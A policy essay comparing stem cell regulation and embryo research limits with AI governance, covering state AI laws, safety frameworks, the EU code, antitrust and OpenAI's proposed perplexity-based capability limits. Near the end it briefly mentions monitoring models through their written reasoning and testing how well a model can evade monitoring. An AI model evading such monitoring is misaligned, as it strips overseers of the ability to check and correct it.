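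Florida doesn't require clinics to report results, so the state has no way to check early claims about the treatments. In GBI Biomanufacturing's *‘Right to Try’ Laws Place Stem Cells Front and Center* (2026), a trade article that a cell manufacturer republished, the Florida surgeon Bruce Werber expects a success rate of over 85% and says the products have no negative side effects. Werber also runs a company in the field, and the article gives no trial data for either claim. He admits that business has been slow to pick up since the law took effect. The manufacturer says it could supply up to 10,000 patients a year.

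Critics expect looser rules to cause more injuries. Stem cell biologists writing in The Salt Lake Tribune (2024) called federal rules the main protection against fake therapies and compared enforcement to Whac-A-Mole, because new sellers appear faster than officials can stop the old ones. Umbilical cord products from Liveyon made many patients sick before the company's founder went to prison.

In *Wyoming stem cell bill is latest risky, anti-FDA state legislation*, Paul Knoepfler doubts the bill's main safeguard, ethics board review, because some boards are willing to approve what unproven clinics do.

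The laws could also hurt companies that run proper trials. A reader of Knoepfler's blog gave the example of Medipost, a South Korean company that raised $140 million for late-stage work on a knee treatment made from cord blood. Its competitors in Florida can start selling a cord product without such a trial. Knoepfler agreed that this was a hidden danger. Supporters of the laws could also cite Medipost, since South Korea approved its treatment in 2012 and Americans still can't buy it. But Medipost has to show American regulators that the treatment works. If its rivals can earn money without doing that, investors have less reason to fund the next trial.

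### Federal politics since 2025

Before he became US health secretary in February 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. promised to end the FDA's "suppression" of stem cells. He has also disclosed having an unproven stem cell procedure. In March he held a meeting on reducing stem cell regulation. A doctor from a stem cell clinic attended, but Peter Marks, the FDA official in charge of cell products, did not.

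Kennedy's department forced Marks out at the end of that month. Marks told *The Wall Street Journal* that Kennedy's team wanted weaker rules for unproven treatments. He said he had offered to compromise by keeping strict rules for risky treatments and relaxing them for safer ones. The two men also had a major conflict over vaccines, so stem cells were probably not the main reason Marks lost his job.

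In June 2025, according to the National Law Review's *What’s Going on with Human Cell and Tissue Products?* (2025), Kennedy asked companies at another meeting which regulations they wanted removed. That month the FDA also withdrew its guide for inspecting tissue businesses and put two senior cell therapy officials on leave. It explained neither decision publicly, and a dispute over one therapy may have been the main reason for the officials' leave. Meanwhile, the House of Representatives voted to increase penalties for breaking tissue safety rules.

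The FDA has had trouble keeping its leaders. In June 2026 the head of its cell and gene therapy office was leaving, and the acting head of the wider biologics center was to take over his duties (Gardner, 2026, *Top FDA gene and cell therapy regulator to step down*). By December the agency had an acting commissioner, and some analysts expected no permanent one for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

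Despite all this, the FDA does not appear to have changed the four criteria that decide which cell products need approval. In August 2026, it warned R3 Medical Companies about products from umbilical cords, the same general type that Utah and Florida allow. The FDA had inspected two of the group's facilities in Arizona the previous winter, so enforcement continued after Kennedy's arrival. The letter is weaker evidence of how the agency would treat a supplier that followed Florida's law.

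Kennedy could loosen the system without rewriting those criteria. In October 2026 he announced that the government would not act against pharmacies that make six unapproved peptides (Jensen, 2026, *HHS to allow compounders to make 6 unapproved peptides*). Peptides are short chains of the building blocks of proteins, and wellness clinics often sell them alongside stem cells. A similar announcement about umbilical cord products would leave state law as the only rule that mattered in practice. A later health secretary could reverse that policy just as easily, but the government might then have many more clinics to close.

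### Treatment abroad

American patients were traveling abroad for cell treatments long before Florida changed its law. After the Regenerative Sciences injunction, a clinic in the Cayman Islands offered the company's procedure under license. Other patients go to Mexico or Panama.

Travel makes injuries harder to trace. One American received injections in China, Argentina and Mexico after a stroke, then developed a growth on his spine that contained someone else's cells. His doctors described the case in 2016 but couldn't tell which clinic was responsible. More recently, American health officials linked infections in three patients to stem cell injections at two Mexican clinics. The patients fell ill after returning home, where local doctors had to identify an unusual bacterium without the clinics' records.

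Other Asian governments have loosened their rules too, though they have not simply copied Japan's.

- South Korea at first allowed hospitals to use unapproved cell treatments only in research. Since February 2025 they can charge patients with serious, rare or incurable diseases, but a national committee must approve the treatment and there must already be clinical research behind it. One aim was to reduce the number of Koreans going to Japan.
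- Taiwan began letting hospitals sell several treatments made from patients' own cells in 2018, with the health ministry approving each hospital's plan. It passed a law in 2024 that also allows conditional approval of cell products for up to five years.
- China issued national regulations, in force since May 2026, under which hospitals can offer new cell treatments after completing clinical research and getting approval from the national health authority.

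All three governments seem to have kept more control over the reviewer than Japan, where a private clinic picks its own review committee. So competition for patients can lead countries to loosen their rules without adopting the loosest ones.

India has moved toward stricter enforcement instead. In September 2026, its health ministry asked state governments to act against doctors and clinics that use stem cells to treat diseases for which they are unproven, Gujarat Samachar (2026) reported. Offenders can face fines or lose their licenses.

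### With AI, the states are stricter

U.S. states have written binding rules for frontier AI developers, but Congress has not. Federal politicians have tried to stop the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1.

President Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that created a Justice Department team to challenge them in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the department has to persuade judges that the law conflicts with an existing federal statute or with the Constitution, for example by placing too heavy a burden on trade between states. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a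 law that would override many state rules. Congress does not appear to have passed one by early December, and New York is still preparing to enforce its RAISE Act from January.

Federal law already overrides Florida's permission to use unapproved stem cells, but federal officials may decide not to enforce that law. On AI, by contrast, federal officials are eager to override the states but have no statute that clearly lets them do so.

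A loose stem cell law in Wyoming affects people elsewhere only if they travel there, but a strict AI law in California can affect users in Wyoming at once, because a developer will usually test a model and write its safety framework once for the whole country. One large state can therefore raise the standard for everyone, which opponents of such laws dislike.

Supporters of a federal override argue that companies can't follow fifty different sets of rules. That is a reasonable concern for small businesses that sell AI products in many states. It is less convincing for frontier developers, since New York's and California's laws are similar and apply only to a handful of large companies. A federal law that replaced these rules with equally strong ones would be an improvement. Overriding them without a replacement would leave the country's most capable models with almost no binding safety rules,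 and would put regulators in a worse position than the FDA is in with cell clinics.

### Open-weight models across borders

National borders give people some protection from foreign stem cell clinics, because patients need time and money to travel and each clinic can treat only a limited number of people. Borders give less protection from an open-weight model released abroad, because people can download it without travelling.

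In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to estimate that China's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, trailed by about six. These estimates suggest that a country can't rely for long on controlling only its own companies. However, an average score can hide a larger gap in a particular dangerous skill, so criminals may have to wait longer than three months for some new abilities.

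Delays at home therefore carry a risk. If American developers waited 90 days, the longest delay Amodei proposed, and Chinese developers didn't, one such delay could erase a three-month American lead. The danger may be smaller than this suggests, because some open-weight developers train partly on the output of closed models and would have less to copy if the leader slowed down. Even so, long delays would be much easier to defend if China imposed them as well.

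Downloading a model is also easier than running it. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and someone compresses each one to four bits:

$$10^{12} \times 4 \text{ bits} = 4 \times 10^{12} \text{ bits} = 500 \text{ gigabytes}$$

That is far more memory than an ordinary computer has, so most people would use such a model through a company that runs it on rented servers. A regulator can require that company to block dangerous requests or check its customers. This would stop many casual users, but not a foreign government or a well-funded criminal group with its own machines. Smaller models that fit on a laptop also keep improving.

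Carpenter's point that international rules matter more for AI than for medicine applies especially to open-weight models. Any agreement would have to apply before release, because a country that joined afterward could do nothing about the copies already on other people's computers.

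## Can scientists and companies govern themselves?

Most countries that allow research on human embryos let scientists grow them in a laboratory for no more than 14 days, though no treaty requires this limit. Britain wrote it into law, while in the United States it came mainly from guidelines that scientists drew up themselves. AI companies have also begun to write their own rules, and in November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a limit on AI that resembles the 14-day one.

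### Rules for research without federal money

Scientists first obtained human embryonic stem cells in 1998, by destroying embryos about five days old. After the US government restricted its funding in 2001, scientists needed private money to make new cell lines, and that money came without the conditions attached to federal grants. The National Academies, private institutions that advise the government on science, wrote guidelines to take the place of those conditions.

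The National Academies' *Guidelines Released for Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2005) summarizes the guidelines. Each institution doing this research was to set up an oversight committee that included experts in biology, law and ethics and members of the public. The committee would have to approve any plan to make new cell lines, and would keep a register of the lines the institution held, with proof of the donors' consent. Researchers were not to pay donors or ask fertility doctors to create more embryos than a patient needed. Researchers were also not to put human embryonic stem cells into monkey embryos, or let any animal that had received such cells breed.

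Compliance was voluntary, but the guidelines called on funders, journals, professional societies and universities to require it. California's new stem cell agency, to which voters had granted $3 billion, was the most important of these funders. The Los Angeles Times' *Stem Cell Research Standards Offered* pointed out that the guidelines could become regulations in practice if the agency adopted them. The agency based its own rules on them the following year.

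King and Perrin (2014) report in *Ethical issues in stem cell research and therapy* that many universities set up the committees, though others gave the work to their existing ethics boards. Oregon Health & Science University went further than the guidelines for a study that edited the genes of human embryos. It convened two extra panels and kept their members' names from the research team, according to *Limitations of gene editing assessments in human preimplantation embryos*. In Japan, a clinic picks the committee that reviews its treatments, but a scientist in Oregon who disliked the university's committee couldn't take the same project to a friendlier one without changing jobs. Still, the university had its own interest in the work, since it would share the credit.

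The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) wrote rules for scientists in all countries. Leonard Zon founded it because stem cell scientists had no organized international forum, according to *100 plus years of stem cell research*. The society published guidelines on embryonic stem cell research in 2006 and on turning stem cells into treatments in 2008. It combined the two in 2016, revised them in 2021, and updated the part on embryo models in August 2025.

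The ISSCR can't fine anyone or close a laboratory. Its guidelines matter because scientists need university posts, grants and publications, and the universities, funders and journals that provide these can insist on the guidelines. Publication also makes breaches easier to find, because scientists have to describe what they did.

Self-governance works less well on someone who is willing to lose a career. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, despite a broad scientific consensus against doing so. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. *Ethical, legal, regulatory, and policy issues concerning embryoids* cites such an incident as evidence that guidelines without enforcement do little to restrain researchers.

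British scientists answer to a regulator with legal powers, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). To get a license for embryo research, they must show that the work serves a purpose listed in the law and that they couldn't do it with existing cell lines or animals, according to *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research*. Growing an embryo for more than 14 days is a crime.

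### Why 14 days?

*How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* (Chan, 2018) traces the limit to two official reports proposing it, one by an American ethics board in 1979 and the other by a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock in 1984. The British Parliament made it law in 1990.

Warnock's committee had two biological reasons for choosing a 14-day limit. The first was that the nervous system starts to develop at about 17 days, so stopping a few days earlier ensured that the embryo could not feel pain. The second was the primitive streak, a line of cells that appears at around 14 days and shows where the body's axis will be. After that the embryo can no longer split into twins, so the committee treated the streak as the beginning of individual development.

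Chan describes the committee's 14-day limit as a policy compromise between supporters and opponents of embryo research, which allowed some research while assuring opponents that the research would stop somewhere. Some people thought that destroying any embryo was like killing a person, and others thought an early embryo was just a ball of cells. No biological discovery would have settled this disagreement, and the committee did not claim that an embryo acquires rights on day 15.

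A numerical limit was easier to enforce than a principle. Warnock said a clear limit was needed because "everyone can count up to 14", according to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026). Scientists know when they fertilized an egg, so an inspector can compare that date with the date the experiment ended, without needing a theory of when life begins. British law also requires scientists to stop if the primitive streak appears before day 14, which covers an embryo that develops unusually fast.

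### What happened when scientists reached the limit

For more than thirty years after Warnock's report, nobody could have broken the 14-day rule because embryos died in the laboratory after about a week. In 2016, two research groups kept embryos alive past the stage at which they would normally implant in the womb. Both ended their experiments on day 13 or 14 and gave the rule as their reason.

Five years later, the ISSCR removed growth beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research. Clark, Brivanlou and colleagues (2021), in *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis*, describe the 14 months of discussion behind the society's new rules on embryos. Most of their working group favored a later limit, mainly because scientists know so little about development between the second and fourth weeks. The case for waiting was that researchers had barely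 begun to study the second week and should first explain to the public what the original 14-day compromise had achieved.

The society allowed a specialized committee to consider a longer experiment only if national law permitted it and public discussion had shown broad support, but the guidelines no longer contained a numerical limit. *Ethical, legal, regulatory, and policy issues concerning embryoids* criticizes the change for leaving no time limit at all. This is true of the guidelines, although many countries still had the limit in their own laws. Outsiders can check whether an experiment exceeded a time limit much more easily than whether a committee judged public support correctly.

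Britain has moved more slowly. The HFEA has recommended a longer limit, and in December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent British ethics body, proposed 30 days. Scientists who wanted to go beyond day 14 would have to justify a specific stopping point for each project, and the HFEA would make that point a condition of the license. Parliament would have to change the law before any research could go past day 14.

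Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, doubts that the rule was ever a moral constraint. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, she points out that it had little effect while nobody could keep embryos alive that long, and that scientists asked for more time once they could do so. She adds that the public hears about the expected medical benefits from the people who want to do the research. The stem cell biologist Robin Lovell-Badge welcomed the Nuffield proposal because so little is known about how organs form in those two weeks.

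Smajdor is right that the scientists gave up very little for three decades. But the two groups in 2016 stopped when continuing would have been scientifically valuable. After scientists reached the limit, the ISSCR kept its version for five years, while the British one was still in force after ten. A professional society can change its rules whenever its members are persuaded, but changing a law requires a vote in parliament, and politicians have little to gain from reopening an argument about embryos.

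### Embryo models have no day zero

Scientists can also get stem cells to form structures that resemble an early embryo. These embryo models do not begin with fertilization, so there is no obvious date from which to count 14 days. They can also skip stages that a real embryo passes through.

In 2016 the ISSCR tried to apply the 14-day limit to any embryo-like structure with the potential to become a human organism. Chan points out that the only way to find out whether a structure has that potential may be to let it develop past the limit. In 2021 the society instead asked whether an embryo model was "integrated", meaning it represented the whole embryo, including the tissues that would support it in the womb. Integrated models needed a full review but were exempt from the 14-day rule.

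The ISSCR (2025) dropped that distinction after only four years and now requires all research on three-dimensional embryo models to have a scientific rationale, a defined endpoint and suitable oversight. It also banned growing a model to the point where it might survive as a baby, and kept its ban on putting one into a womb.

*A two-tier framework for responsible research on human embryo models*, published in *Cell* in January 2026, proposes firmer limits. It starts from one fixed principle, that no model should ever become able to feel pain or have other sensory experiences. Ordinary research would stop at about the equivalent of day 28 of development, marked either by the closing of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, or by the appearance of limb buds together with a set number of somites, the blocks of tissue that form the spine and muscles. Research could continue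 to the equivalent of day 56 under stricter oversight. The paper puts that later limit well before the earliest stage at which anyone argues that sentience might begin.

This seems a sensible way to replace a time limit, because a trained person can see limb buds, but nobody can tell by looking whether a cluster of cells is sentient. Because the markers serve a fixed principle, scientists also couldn't extend the limit just because they had become able to pass it. The remaining weakness is that an embryo model might develop nerve tissue without growing limb buds or a complete neural tube.

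Britain has had a voluntary code of practice for embryo models since July 2024. The Nuffield Council argued in PoliticsHome that self-regulation could not prevent a minister or court from suddenly deciding that a model was legally an embryo. A similar interpretation has effectively halted the research in Australia. The council therefore wants a law that distinguishes the models from embryos. Scientists may need legislation to protect them as well as the public.

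### Clinics needed nothing from the profession

Clinics selling unproven treatments get their money from patients. They don't need grants or journal publications, so the funders and journals that made university scientists follow the guidelines couldn't make the clinics do the same. The number of clinics kept rising while the ISSCR was refining its rules.

In June 2010 the society tried informing patients directly. Through its "Submit a Clinic" website, people could send in the name of a clinic they were considering. The society would ask the clinic whether it had a medical ethics committee and whether a regulator such as the FDA oversaw it, then publish the answers. A clinic could meet both conditions and still sell a treatment that didn't work.

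Some clinics responded with lawyers' letters challenging the society's right to ask. *Stem-Cell Scientists Grapple with Clinics Offering Unproved Therapies* (Ledford, 2011) reported that the society's legal advice was reassuring, but that everyone knew lawsuits would quickly use up its money. The society suspended the service in February 2011. At its annual meeting that June, the biologist Irving Weissman asked the audience whether the society should risk being sued, and the members couldn't agree.

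Meanwhile, the International Cellular Medicine Society, a group of doctors and patients that was friendlier to stem cell clinics, offered to accredit them. One of its founders was the medical director of Regenerative Sciences, the Colorado company that the FDA took to court in 2010. A patient comparing the two official-looking societies would have had no easy way to tell which was independent of the clinics.

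The ISSCR could have avoided some of this risk by publishing only facts from public records, such as whether the FDA had approved a clinic's product. This would have told patients less about each clinic, but the society would have depended less on the clinics' cooperation. After it gave up vetting clinics, the society kept publishing general advice for patients and later publicly supported FDA and FTC action against clinics.

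Japan's clinics operate legally, so its professional society has a different task. In March 2025 the Japanese Society for Regenerative Medicine issued a declaration calling for "Explorative Therapy", an ethical and scientific framework that would include treatments clinics may sell before formal approval. The society's *Unproven Cell & Gene Therapies* (2025) said it was working on ways to put the framework into practice. It would be useful for the framework to include a published grade for the evidence behind each treatment, but this would change little if clinics with poor grades could keep selling as before, and the society has no power to stop them. The health ministry could enforce the grades by requiring clinics to show them in advertisements and refusing new plans that fell below a minimum.

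### Safety frameworks

Large AI developers' counterpart to research guidelines is the safety framework. In it, a developer typically names a few severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and describes a level of ability that would make each risk serious. It then tests its models for that ability and lists the safeguards it will need if a model has that ability. Anthropic published the first well-known framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one by February 2025, but some missed the deadline.

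The developer writes the framework, can change it, and usually runs the tests. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. There is a case for this, since a careful company that falls far behind loses its influence over the technology, but it also means the least careful developer can weaken everyone's rules. A university oversight committee has a conflict of interest too, but it doesn't lower its consent standards when another university does.

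California has made these promises partly enforceable. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a framework and can face a penalty for failing to follow it. The developer still decides most of what the framework contains, so it can lower its risk of a penalty by promising less.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, goes further. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, academics and campaigners. Its chapter on safety and security applies to models in the AI Act's systemic-risk tier. Developers who sign it agree to assess four risks in particular:

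- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people.

They must also decide in advance what level of each risk they would accept, and give the Commission a framework and a report on each model.

The AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign the voluntary code. A company that follows the code can more easily show that it complies with the law, while one that refuses has to convince the Commission by other means. The Commission thus gives the code much of the force that funders and journals gave to the stem cell guidelines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. However, the code lets each developer set its own limits, so developers facing the same risk could choose very different ones.

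### The White House accord

President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Its commitments are voluntary. The administration calls all AI "super intelligence", so readers can infer little from the title about what the accord covers.

The first deadlines came two months later. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

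The companies are to hire their auditors a month before the standards exist, so each will negotiate its first contract without knowing exactly what the auditor must check. A company could hire a firm that suits it and then be reluctant to switch. The deadlines are still useful, because anyone can see in January whether a company has an auditor. The most effective next step would be for federal agencies to buy AI only from companies that meet the standards, much as California's stem cell agency funded only scientists who followed its rules.

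### Could an agreement to slow down be illegal?

An agreement among competing AI companies to hold back better products could harm their customers in the way antitrust law exists to prevent. Scientists' agreement not to grow embryos past 14 days didn't raise this problem, because it didn't restrict the supply of anything they sold.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks on safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

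Similar public statements don't prove an agreement, and American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for legislation. The legal risk increases if they privately agree on dates or limits, and good intentions might not be a defense. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule barring members from competing on price. The society had argued that cheap bids led to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the idea that competition itself was dangerous.

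A limit on dangerous models is easier to defend than a ban on low prices, and a judge might well agree, but companies will be cautious until one does. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance that let companies share test methods and safety findings, but not prices or release plans, would remove much of the uncertainty. If a legislature set the limit, companies wouldn't need to agree on one among themselves.

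### OpenAI's proposed limits

On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). The limits would change over time.

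The suggested measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the technical case for it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most of what AI models can do comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict an enormous amount of data.

A tester gives the model a text it has not seen and records the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. If there are *N* tokens and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability for token *i*, the loss *L* and the perplexity are

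$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5's loss on OpenAI's private code was about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when that loss reached about 0.76. Those losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1.

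Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

Like the 14-day rule, this would be a numerical limit that stands in for a danger nobody can measure directly. Warnock's committee never specified what would justify a later limit, so scientists and ethicists have had to argue about that from the beginning. Pachocki's proposal would improve on the rule by having companies write down in advance what would justify changing the limit.

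### Everyone can count to 14, but not to 0.70

Every laboratory measures a day the same way, but each AI company measures loss on its own private code and splits text into tokens in its own way. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token.

Suppose two equally good models predict the same file, and the losses on all its tokens add up to 900 for each of them. One company splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200:

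$$\frac{900}{1000} = 0.90 \qquad\qquad \frac{900}{1200} = 0.75$$

The second company would appear much closer to a limit of 0.70. An outside body could correct this by measuring the loss per character on a text kept secret from every company. It would have to replace the text regularly, or companies could learn what kind of material it contained and train for it.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own, but he raised more fundamental objections. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it does not measure what the model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good results on tasks such as writing code.

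Four OpenAI models in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), which summarizes Kaplan's figures, show the size of that gain. The last column is an index of general ability that Anthropic uses internally.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the closest of the four to Pachocki's limit, but o3 is the most capable. Anthropic designed the index, so outsiders should check it, but the difference between GPT-4o and o1 is too large to dismiss easily. Three Anthropic models had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

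Kaplan also warns that developers could change the number by adjusting their training or the format of the test. His most serious objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Embryo research has seen a similar shift, since scientists can use embryo models to study stages that the 14-day rule puts off limits in real embryos. In that case, though, Clark and colleagues regard the alternative as ethically better.

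Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so his view is closer to Kaplan's than it may seem. Kaplan would measure general ability, how well a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. British embryo law already combines measures by requiring scientists to stop at day 14 or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. An AI limit could likewise apply as soon as a model reached a certain loss or passed a test of dangerous ability. A company that kept its model's loss high and relied on reinforcement learning would then still reach the limit through the test.

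### A limit that companies may soon reach

The 14-day rule cost scientists nothing when they accepted it, and they had decades to get used to it. AI companies would have far less time. From 0.76, a limit of 0.70 is only about a quarter as far away as the improvement since GPT-3.5, which came out in 2022:

$$\frac{0.76 - 0.70}{0.99 - 0.76} \approx 0.26$$

Companies would therefore have to stop while they were earning money from each improvement and their investors expected more. This makes the promise more meaningful than the scientists' promise in 1984, but also much more likely to fail. OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". It is encouraging that a company would do this at all, but a pause that a company chooses and ends itself is weak evidence that it would stop at a limit set by others.

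Someone would also have to check what the companies do. OpenAI's essays name no outside verifier, according to The Rupture Brief, whereas Kaplan's reply includes evaluators working inside the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic had already announced a plan, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, to bring in evaluators from several organizations who would see much the same systems and data as its own risk staff.

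METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) shows both the value and the limits of such access. METR, an American research organization, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the removals, so readers at least know that they can't check much of the reasoning.

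Like AI companies, British embryo laboratories have secrets, but the HFEA can inspect the laboratories without their permission and take away their licenses. An AI company could let a government body see the evidence it hides from competitors. To check a limit based on loss, that body would need the company's models and a secret test text. It could then publish whether a model had crossed the limit without revealing how the company trained it.
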